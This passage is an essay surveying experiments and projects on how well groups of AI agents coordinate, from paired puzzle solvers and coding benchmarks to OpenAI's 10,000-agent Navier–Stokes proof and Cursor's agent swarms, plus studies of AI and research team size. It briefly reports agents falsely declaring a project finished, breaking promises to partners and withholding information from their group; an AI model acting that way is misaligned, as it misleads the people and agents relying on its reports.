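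Trammell proposes measuring how far research can be split by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The main difficulty is separating the effect of group size from the growing difficulty of the problem. A group of 1,000 agents would use up the easy improvements sooner than a group of ten, and might then slow down even if it divided the work perfectly. Recording how long each group took to reach the same level of efficiency, as well as how far it got, would help separate the two effects.

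## Experiments on coordination between AI agents

Researchers have run small versions of the test that Trammell proposes. Most compare a group of agents with a single agent doing the same work, which measures coordination costs fairly directly. The largest group had 100 agents, whereas OpenAI used about 10,000 in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

### Two copies with half a puzzle each

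Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether copies of a model avoid coordination costs, in *The Collaboration Tax*. They took 32 kinds of puzzle that one copy could usually solve alone and gave each of two copies half of the information. In one kind, each copy sees about half the squares of a maze, and together they must find a route through it. In another, each knows half of the parent–child links in a family tree, and they must work out who is descended from whom. The copies can communicate only by message, and they stop when one declares the answer final or after 50 exchanges.

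This setup removes many of the reasons human teams lose effort. The copies have the same training, neither is busy with another project, and they submit a single answer, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. Sun and colleagues call any remaining loss the "collaboration tax" and base its definition on Marschak's theory of teams.

They tested 11 models, running each one 50 times on every kind of puzzle and scoring the answers from 0 to 1. On average, pairs lost 28% of the score that one copy achieved with the whole puzzle. The weakest models lost about half. The strongest lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 in pairs, a loss of about 6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 8%. (Sun and colleagues describe the 0.932 as a pair's score in one place and as a single agent's in another, but only the first description fits their other figures.)

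Some of the loss could arise because two half-finished maps are hard to combine, even for a single agent. To check this, Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both halves without merging them first. The table shows the average scores of all 11 models.

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two separate halves | Two copies, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
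| Relationships, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent combined the halves with little trouble. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two copies had to combine them together, so most of the loss came from coordination.

It is also avoidable, at least for puzzles this small. One copy could send its half word for word, which would leave the other in almost the same position as the agent in the middle column. But copies that had spent a month on different experiments would have far too much to send this way.

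Sun and colleagues did not pair equally strong models from different companies, so their experiment cannot show whether having the same training helps. They paired three strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of the weak model scored 0.35. When GPT-5 replaced one of them, the score rose to 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model spoke first. Both figures are above the midpoint between the scores of two weak copies and two copies of GPT-5, so the stronger partner made up for some of the weaker one's failings. In an earlier experiment that used only the maze, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (*The Collaboration Gap*, 2026) recovered most of the loss by letting a strong model begin the conversation.

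The mixed pairs also asked each other more questions about spatial and relationship puzzles than identical pairs did. Sun and colleagues suggest that partners who differ have to ask about things that identical partners leave unasked. If so, copies may take more for granted, even if they misunderstand one another less, as Sotala expects.

### Where the conversations failed

Sun and colleagues had an AI model describe what went wrong in 700 failed conversations. They sorted the descriptions into four stages at which a conversation can fail:

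- Grounding: a copy states something that neither half of the puzzle supports. In one maze, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns of its own map. Its partner never questioned the walls that resulted, and the two planned their route around them.
- Querying: a copy does not ask for information it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without asking for any, and filled in one of 12 answers correctly.
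- Integration: the copies settle on an answer before putting together what they know. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended their conversation after agreeing on the first step through a maze.
- Re-derivation: a copy accepts its partner's answer without working through it again. In another maze, one copy drew a combined map, proposed a route through a square that it had just marked as a wall, and ended the conversation in the same message.

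About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. Apart from the sudden endings, people commonly make these mistakes too. For example, the programmer and statistician who disagreed about pixels and micrometres had also failed to ask for clarification.

Sun and colleagues recovered 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%) by giving the copies better instructions. The instructions were to give a source for every figure, ask at least one specific question, write out their combined information before proposing an answer, and redo each other's reasoning before finishing. The conversations took fewer turns, but the copies wrote 43% more text.

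### Pairs of programmers

The losses were larger in programming, which is closer to research than solving mazes is. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the standard solutions changed the same code in conflicting ways. The agents worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time. After the agents finished, the researchers merged the two sets of changes, and a pair succeeded only if both features passed testing.

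Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent that added both features. Messaging each other made the agents less likely to make conflicting edits to the same lines, but no more likely to succeed. Many messages were vague or came too late, and agents broke promises. In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, but its partner replied with the details of the edit and went ahead.

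The same two models lost only 6% to 8% on the puzzles. Scoring probably explains part of the difference, since a pair could earn partial credit for a puzzle but got nothing for a program with one faulty feature. The programming task also changed as the agents worked, so an agent's description of its code may be out of date a few minutes later, whereas half a maze stays the same throughout a conversation.

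CooperBench probably overstates the loss in a real project, because neither agent in a pair could repair the program after the merge. Programmers normally combine their changes, run the tests and fix what breaks. The single agent could do this with its two features, but the pair never saw the combined result. A laboratory could avoid much of this problem by having one agent test and fix the merged program.

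CooperBench predicts that progress will come from training models to collaborate rather than from better prompts. The puzzle experiment suggests that prompts can help too, though its tasks were much simpler.

### Groups of up to 100 agents

With more than two agents, losses can become much worse. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, divided data equally among groups of 2 to 100 copies of a model. The agents had to work out an answer that depended on all the data, and the researchers compared them with a single agent that received everything. They define the relative coordination cost of a group of k agents as

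1 − S(k)/S(1),

where S(k) is the group's success rate and S(1) is the single agent's. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and two agents succeed 41% of the time, the relative coordination cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%.

The 30 tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, such as finding the largest number, every agent can send one result to a collector. In the middle level, which includes running totals, each agent mainly needs information from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need information from any other. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, then the group's, with the relative coordination cost in brackets.

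| Agents | One collector | Neighbours | Everyone with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82% (15%) | 90%, 62% (31%) | 80%, 41% (49%) |
| 10 | 77%, 51% (33%) | 73%, 22% (70%) | 60%, 9% (85%) |
| 50 | 33%, 18% (46%) | 30%, 6% (80%) | 27%, 0% (100%) |
| 100 | 20%, 10% (50%) | 13%, 5% (62%) | 10%, 0% (100%) |

Large groups look worse partly because their shortfall is expressed as a fraction of the single agent's score, which was lower in comparisons with larger groups. Each agent in a group received the same amount of data regardless of group size, so the single agent had to read 25 times as much when compared with a group of 50 as when compared with a pair. On the hardest tasks, two agents scored 39 percentage points below the single agent and 50 agents scored 27 points below it, but the relative shortfall rose from 49% to 100%.

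The single agent is the closest thing in these experiments to a unified AI researcher. Its success rate on the easiest tasks also fell, from 97% to 20%, as the data grew. Dividing the reading among copies, the obvious way around a limited working memory, gave worse results here at every size.

The failures came more from how agents used information than from a lack of communication. Some agents answered too soon. In one run, an agent submitted 208 after hearing from only 28 of the 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. In another, 100 agents produced 12 different answers. Other agents received all the data but miscalculated. Groups often organised themselves sensibly, and on easy tasks one agent tended to start collecting the others' information without being told to. On the hardest tasks, having such a leader reduced success because that agent had to take in too much information, similar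 to how the head of a large laboratory can delay everyone else.

These results are weak evidence of how well the best AI systems would coordinate. Liu and colleagues tested only three models, all free to download, with average success rates from 8% to 37%. They also measured success as the share of agents that gave the right answer, whereas a laboratory usually needs only one agent to find it. And a sensible laboratory would sort numbers with an ordinary program. The tasks are useful because the researchers know exactly which information each agent needs, but the losses would not carry over to a project that people had divided well.

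### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the task. The widest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with groups that had the same total computing budget. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of tests). In some groups the agents never communicated, and a final step simply joined their answers together. In others, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it, the agents discussed it as equals, or the group did both.

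The table shows how the average score of the best and worst type of group compared with that of one agent.

| Task | Score of one agent | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.35 | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.32 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.63 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.34 | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 0.52 | −2% | −15% |
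| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.57 | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a company, another can read its official filings, and a third can look at its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent had to search these areas one after another and ran out of budget before it had gone very deep.

In the Minecraft task, an agent has to make an object by following a recipe in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials into place and finish in three turns. A group might assign the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and making the object to a third, even though the first two jobs took very little work. The agents then used their limited budget to tell one another things that a single agent would have seen for itself.

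Averaged over all tasks and types of group, extra agents changed the score by −0.3%. That average has little practical meaning because it depends on how many divisible tasks the researchers happened to include. The budget was also fixed and very small, at about 4,800 tokens per attempt. An AI laboratory that added agents would normally also give them more computing power, in the hope of finishing sooner. Kim and colleagues did not test whether groups would do better under those conditions.

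Groups of agents failed less often when they checked one another's work. Single agents failed at 53% of the tasks, and groups without any communication failed at 63%. Groups with a central coordinator failed at 54%, and groups that held discussions among equals failed at 52%. With either form of checking, then, groups failed about as often as single agents. But checking took many more turns, with a centrally coordinated group using 28 and a single agent seven.

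Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold without communication and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how much wrong answers increased. The share of tasks that groups failed was at most about 1.3 times the single agent's.

### Better organisation

The best-organised groups can be much faster than a single agent, but there is no good evidence for one ideal size. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when its agents worked as equals.

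Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested groups of up to 32 agents on eight web programming tasks and report an optimum near eight agents, the size at which each agent uses the fewest tokens on average. This is an odd target, because the average per agent can fall while the total rises. Suppose one agent builds an online shop with 8,000 tokens, and eight agents need 32,000. Each of the eight uses only 4,000 tokens, but the shop takes four times as many tokens to build. In the experiment, total token use also kept rising as groups grew. The measure also leaves out the quality of the programs and how long they took to write, so it cannot show that eight agents did better work than four, or than one.

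Wu and colleagues then tested a structure modelled on a surgical team, which Brooks had recommended for human programmers. A coordinator gives specialists their tasks and passes on most of their messages. On five programming tasks, this team of agents completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer on average, mostly because of one slow task. With only five tasks, the difference in completion rate could easily be due to chance.

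Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, approached the problem by deciding in advance which work to divide. Their system first breaks a job into parts and estimates how many tokens each will take to write. It then divides a group of parts among several workers only if

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ > max(t₁, …, tₙ) + E + A.

The left side is the length of the work if one agent writes each part in turn. On the right, only the length of the longest part counts, because the workers write at the same time. E is the effort they spend rediscovering what the planner already knows, and A is the effort of making their parts consistent.

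Suppose a job has four parts of 5,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 3,000 tokens. One agent working alone would write all 16,000. If E is zero and A is 2,000, the figure for working in parallel is 7,000, so the work should be divided. If the parts are closely connected and A is 12,000, the figure rises to 17,000, and one agent should write everything. SquidAgent's estimates may be wrong, so it leaves a margin and works in parallel only when the left side of the formula is at least about 1.9 times the right.

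The system reduces E by starting every worker from the planner's own session, so each begins with the planner's memory of the job. This is a modest version of what Shulman imagined for copied minds. The planner reduces A by writing shared rules for things such as names and formats before the workers begin.

Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with Claude Code and six other systems on nine jobs, including games, an online shop and a mathematics textbook. All the systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SquidAgent produced 38.1 words of finished work per second, 2.2 times as many as Claude Code. A stronger Claude model judged their work to be about equal in quality. Most of the other multi-agent systems were slower than Claude Code, so the gain did not come simply from using more agents.

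On the four jobs for which the researchers switched off one feature at a time, all three mattered:

| Version of SquidAgent | Words per second | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 42.9 | |
| Always works in parallel where it can | 29.1 | −32% |
| Workers start without the planner's memory | 30.9 | −28% |
| No shared rules written beforehand | 32.6 | −24% |

The third row is good evidence that copying an agent's memory, as well as its weights, saves effort, but the saving applies only to what the planner knew at the start.

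Serial work still limited the speedup. For a reference book on mathematics, SquidAgent's workers wrote six chapters at the same time, then one agent wrote four appendices in turn because they referred to one another so often. If all ten parts were equally long, writing the chapters in parallel would at most double the speed. SquidAgent was 1.8 times as fast as Claude Code. When workers also wrote the appendices in parallel, the book took longer.

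### Stronger models and harder tasks

Better models will probably lose less to coordination, but the evidence is mixed. In the puzzle experiment, the loss fell steadily as models became more capable, and copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on constraint puzzles.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models and found that the more capable ones did not consistently cooperate better. They told agents to maximise their whole group's revenue, and agents lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Some capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing improved the performance of these models. Explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models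 that had tried to cooperate but lacked the skill.

This is a problem for the argument about copies, which assumes that agents with a common goal will act on it. Copying a model does not guarantee that, because if the model tends to withhold information, all its copies will too. The remedy is to train or instruct the model differently, which is easier than changing the habits of a thousand people.

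Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely helped once a single agent could succeed on about 45% of a task. The later version of their study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), treats this as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and several, not as a universal law. When one agent already does well, a second has less to add and communicating still takes effort, so the rule does not mean that strong models are worse at coordinating. On a harder task, the same model might fall below 45% and benefit from help.

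Nearly all the models in these experiments are out of date. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best available in 2025, but their makers have since released much stronger ones. The same is true of o3 and the three models in Silo-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which SquidAgent used, is no longer close to the best either. The losses on the same tasks are probably smaller for today's leading models, so a laboratory would be unwise to plan around figures such as 28% or 50%.

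Coordination costs may persist as models improve, because people will give better models harder work. In CooperBench, a single agent's advantage over a pair was greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on easy tasks, where pairs also did well, and on hard ones, where even the single agent usually failed. As models improve, tasks that are now too hard for them will become moderately difficult, and the gap may widen there.

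None of these experiments involved open-ended research. The puzzles had known answers, and the agents together always had all the information they needed. The programmers had a description of each feature and a set of tests to show whether it worked. In research, agents would find it harder to decide what to pass on, but they would also have advantages that were missing from most of these experiments, such as weeks to notice and correct a misunderstanding. The experiments show that copies with identical weights can perform much worse when they divide a task, even one that a single copy finds easy. Instructions, checking and a shared starting memory all helped, which gives some reason to think that laboratories can reduce this loss.

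## Agent groups and human teams in actual research

Unlike the agents in those experiments, the agents in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations were asked to find out something nobody knew. Programmers have also put hundreds of agents to work on a single piece of software. These projects don't measure coordination costs well, because nobody ran the same project with fewer agents, but they show which ways of organising a large group have worked.

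### 10,000 agents on one proof

For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and begins smoothly can "blow up", meaning the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

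According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

That is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour. A group of 10,000 has almost 50 million possible pairs, so even if every message had been between a different pair, only about 5% of the pairs would have been in touch. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message they sent, which suggests they spent most of their effort on their own work rather than on conversation.

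These averages are rough. The totals may include other groups that worked on the same problem, in which case the successful group sent fewer than 270 messages per agent. The 10,000 figure is also only the number of agents running at the same time, so more may have taken part over the 88 hours.

The agents cannot all have read every message. If the average message was 100 tokens long (an invented figure), the messages totaled 270 million tokens, 270 times what a working memory of one million tokens can hold. Most agents must have worked without knowing what most of the others were doing. OpenAI has not explained how the agents within a group decided who would do what, which would reveal more about coordination than any other part of the project.

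### How OpenAI divided the work

The official statement of the problem has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can blow up. OpenAI gave the versions to separate groups, much like numbering copies so that they don't all try the same approach. The groups working on A and B turned out to be trying to prove the wrong answer. Their effort was lost to searching rather than coordination, since a mathematician working alone would not have known which answer to pursue either.

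Agents could send messages only within their own group, so people had to manage the groups. OpenAI's staff had also set agents to work on some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that solutions to these equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to start from. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

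The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pick out the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of help. Keeping the groups apart at first kept their ideas varied, and sharing only selected insights later meant that thousands of agents didn't have to read one another's notes.

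Some of the work was serial despite the number of agents. They could not build on the Euler proof until another group had found it, and checking the finished Navier–Stokes proof by computer took a further 17 hours.

In this project, then, humans managed a large group of agents. Nobody knows whether the agents would have dropped the other problems and pooled their insights at the right moments without being told to.

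### Why a proof is easy to put together

Mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well because a computer can check the result. OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. If one agent proves an intermediate result in Lean, another can use it after reading only its statement, without knowing how the first agent proved it or whether that agent is reliable. OpenAI does not say whether its agents checked intermediate results this way during the search. Even a single check at the end would have exposed any parts that did not fit together.

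Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. But reading one statement is far less work than reading a proof by 10,000 authors. The nerve-cell laboratory would have no such shortcut, because a computer could confirm that its software ran but not that the microscopist had photographed the right cells.

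A proof that is easy to check can still be hard to understand. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians thought they had not learned much from the proof. The agents had saved effort by not explaining their work as they went along, which left people to explain it afterwards.

### Smaller groups on related problems

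Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic have solved closely related problems with a much smaller human team. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by September they had been working in this area with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year. In November they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations.

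| Result | Who found it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, no outside force (September) | Nearly 100 OpenAI agents | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force (September) | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | About 88 hours |
| Euler, no outside force (November) | Three mathematicians with heavy use of AI | After more than a year on this and related problems |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force (November) | Two mathematicians with heavy use of AI | After more than a year on this and related problems |

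In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the November results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof, by three people, is human-readable. The Navier–Stokes proof follows a strategy that experts can recognise but still needs to be written up properly. Both have versions in Lean. The third result is an enormous proof that Alpöge produced with an internal AI model, and it exists only in Lean. Tao thought it would help that mathematicians could at least ask a human author about it.

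The two people also had AI, so their result doesn't show that two people alone can match 10,000 agents. Nobody has published how many copies they ran or for how long, and the author list leaves out the AI, as in other papers that rely on it.

### What fewer agents would have done

OpenAI's two results do not show the effect of group size either. If all the agents had worked the whole time, the Navier–Stokes group would have used 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many as the Euler group. But it also worked on a harder problem, started from the Euler proof and, for part of the time, used a better model. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the number of agents.

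A large group can also succeed without coordinating at all. Suppose each agent, working alone, had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the proof in the time available. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it is then

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

With 1,000 agents it would be about 18%. In this hypothetical case the agents never communicate, and the larger group does better only because it has more chances to succeed. The real agents did exchange messages, but the number of messages does not show how many were useful.

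The agents also had help from outside the group. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and such rumours make a problem look more worth attempting. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and Buckmaster's team both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The two had already shown that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular outside force, and the remaining step was to do it with a smooth force. A thousand agents might have been enough for that step, but even 10,000 might have failed without the strategy.

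OpenAI could find out by running groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each, with the same model, prompts and time. That would be expensive. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing for the September work cost several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million. Repeating the Euler project would be a more realistic test because it was cheaper.

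### Hundreds of programmers

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, has described in much more detail what went wrong when it ran large groups of agents. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin explains how the company tried to build a web browser from scratch with hundreds of agents.

At first all the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice in the file. To stop two agents from taking the same task, the system let only one agent at a time lock and change the file. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks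 and made small, safe changes. They worked for long periods without making progress.

This caution is surprising, because the agents had no careers to protect and did not need anyone's permission. Wilson Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, attributes it to the lack of structure. No agent was responsible for the whole project, and small changes were less likely to conflict with other agents' work. AI groups can apparently become cautious even without those pressures. Xu and colleagues found the opposite in human teams, where flat teams tended to do more novel work, although building a browser is very different from choosing a research question.

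Cursor next tried putting one agent in charge of planning, handing out tasks, reviewing code and merging the results. The agent coped badly. It sometimes stopped for no reason, did the work itself or announced that the project was finished when it was not. In the design that worked, a planner divides the project into tasks and writes no code. If part of the project is too big, it appoints another planner for that part, which can appoint further planners in the same way. Workers never communicate with one another. Each takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the program and reports back to the planner that requested it.

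People also use this kind of hierarchy to reduce the number of conversations, and Cursor ran into a familiar problem with it. The company had added an agent to check and combine all the changes, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for that agent. Cursor removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because a single typing mistake could halt the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, and it recommends a final clean-up before release.

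Some of the delay came from an overloaded disk, not from how the agents were organised. Hundreds of them shared one machine and compiled the program (turned its code into a form the computer could run) at the same time. Splitting the program into many independent parts reduced the time spent compiling and made the system several times as fast.

The browser project produced more than a million lines of code in about a week, but line counts measure activity rather than progress, and Cursor later showed how misleading they can be. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor asked an old and a new version of its system to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the tests. Cursor tried four combinations of models with each version.

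| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Commits in two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicting changes, Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Final lines of code, Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |

With the same models, the old system made about 70 times as many changes as the new one and achieved less, which is good evidence that organisation matters. The result also casts doubt on Wilson Lin's earlier statement that hundreds of workers could share one program "with minimal conflicts", although the old system ran much faster in the later test than it had on the browser.

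One cause of the waste was duplicated work. Two planners would unknowingly design the same component in different places, and the old system ended up with three separate packages for SQL, a language for querying databases. To prevent this, Cursor had agents record decisions in shared documents. Code that depended on a decision had to link to the relevant document, and the computer checked the link. Cursor also tested giving every new agent a short guide written by the agents. In effect, this made the agents pooled copies, though the guide's strict length limit meant they could share very little through it.

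The cheapest combination used an expensive model to plan and a cheaper one to do the work, rather than copies of one model. It cost $1,339 in total, compared with $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both. The cheaper model was good enough once the expensive one had settled the difficult questions.

Cursor sells this kind of system, so it has a reason to publicise its successes, and its test did not compare the group with one agent given the same budget. Software also resembles mathematics in that a computer can test the result. The company's failures are more informative than its successes. Twenty copies of a capable model, with the same goal and no rivalry, did the work of two or three until somebody organised them differently.

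### Whether AI is making human teams smaller

AI could also reduce coordination costs without large groups of agents, by letting people work in smaller teams. The recent rise in solo papers suggests that this may be happening, but studies have had conflicting results on whether research that uses AI is done by smaller teams.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; updated version published in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues found that research teams using AI were smaller. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and used a language model to identify those that applied AI. These papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average than the others, a difference of 19%. Junior scientists, meaning those who had not yet led a project, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Papers that applied AI averaged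 1.99 junior and 3.58 established scientists, compared with 2.89 and 4.01 on other papers.

The papers mainly used older AI methods, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in data, which could not do a colleague's job. Such research can often be done with a computer and an existing dataset, whereas a typical biology paper needs people at a laboratory bench. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between computational and experimental work more than any effect of AI on a given project.

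*Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023), however, found that in the year scientists first used AI, their AI papers tended to have one more co-author than their other papers, usually a computer scientist. These papers predate chatbots that could write code for a biologist, so the extra co-author may be less necessary now.

A study of funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funding agency also found larger teams in projects that planned to use AI (Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*). These projects covered a broader set of tasks and devoted more of their resources to people. Ambitious projects may be more likely both to use AI and to need many people. The finding is compatible with shorter author lists, because a project with eight members could publish four papers with four authors each.

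Bianchini and Coroama, whose study of contribution statements found a narrower division of labour after ChatGPT, also recorded team sizes. The average number of authors on multi-author PLOS ONE papers fell 6%, from 6.62 in 2018–2019 to 6.23 in 2024–2025. Only newly formed teams shrank, from 6.90 to 6.43 members, while teams whose members had all published together before grew from 4.19 to 4.85. Every team had access to ChatGPT, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The changes in the division of labour are also subtle. On a simple average, each author worked on 3.2 of the six kinds of task in both periods, and the narrowing appears only against the earlier trend or after statistical adjustment.

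### A forecast that teams will grow and then shrink

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. AI does some of the work that team members used to do, so each project needs fewer people. It also makes projects cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of them. At first the second effect can be stronger, and the laboratory hires, but once AI does nearly everything, there is little left to hire people for.

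In the simplest version of the model, AI could eventually do every task except the leader's. Let s be the share of tasks it already does, r the cost of having AI do a task relative to paying a person, and β a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly output responds to additional work. The number of members is then proportional to

(1 − s) × [1 − (1 − r)s]^(−1/(1−β)).

The first factor is the share of the work left for people, and the second is the amount of work the laboratory takes on. If r is smaller than β, the number of members peaks when

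s = (β − r) / (β(1 − r)).

The table uses Fourie's benchmark values (β = 0.6 and r = 0.1) and sets both quantities to 1 for a laboratory without AI.

| Share of tasks AI does | Work the laboratory takes on | Human members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 98% | 209 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

The curve's shape is more believable than its height. Few laboratories could find the money or the good ideas for 93 times as much research, and without that expansion they would start to shrink much earlier. The model also contains no coordination cost except the leader's limited attention. Its teams grow and shrink because of the price of labour, so even if the forecast comes true, it will not show that coordination had been holding people back.

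Fourie looked for an effect of AI on team size in 36,186 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) from 2,279 heads of research groups. If AI were changing team size, it should have changed differently for computational researchers than for those who do physical work. Fourie detected no difference through December 2025, or in provisional data to June 2026, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. It may also have been too early to look, since a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists found that their use of coding agents began to rise sharply only in late December 2025.

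This can be consistent with the rise in solo papers. Fourie followed people who were already leading research between 2015 and 2019. If the new solo papers come mostly from students, newcomers or people outside universities, established groups could carry on as before.

Fourie estimated the date of the peak from METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI models complete half the time, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. If the typical research task takes eight hours, Fourie assumes that AI does 91% of tasks once it can complete 81-hour ones half the time. In a field where AI could do everything but the leader's work, the peak would most likely come in early 2027, or in mid-2028 if researchers take six months to two years to adopt new tools and publish the results. Algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science, come closest to that description.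 Fields that depend on physical work would peak later or keep their large teams.

The dates depend on the doubtful assumption that progress on software carries over to research. They also depend on near-complete adoption of AI. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the tasks that AI could do, the peak occurs in only about half of Fourie's simulations, and below that range it does not occur. The share of solo papers on arXiv has risen in all eight of its subject areas, whereas the model predicts that the most easily automated fields will turn first.

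Fourie plans to test the forecast in the first half of 2030, using records through the end of 2029. If AI has passed the threshold by then and author counts in those two fields have not peaked, the model or one of the assumptions behind its dates must be wrong.
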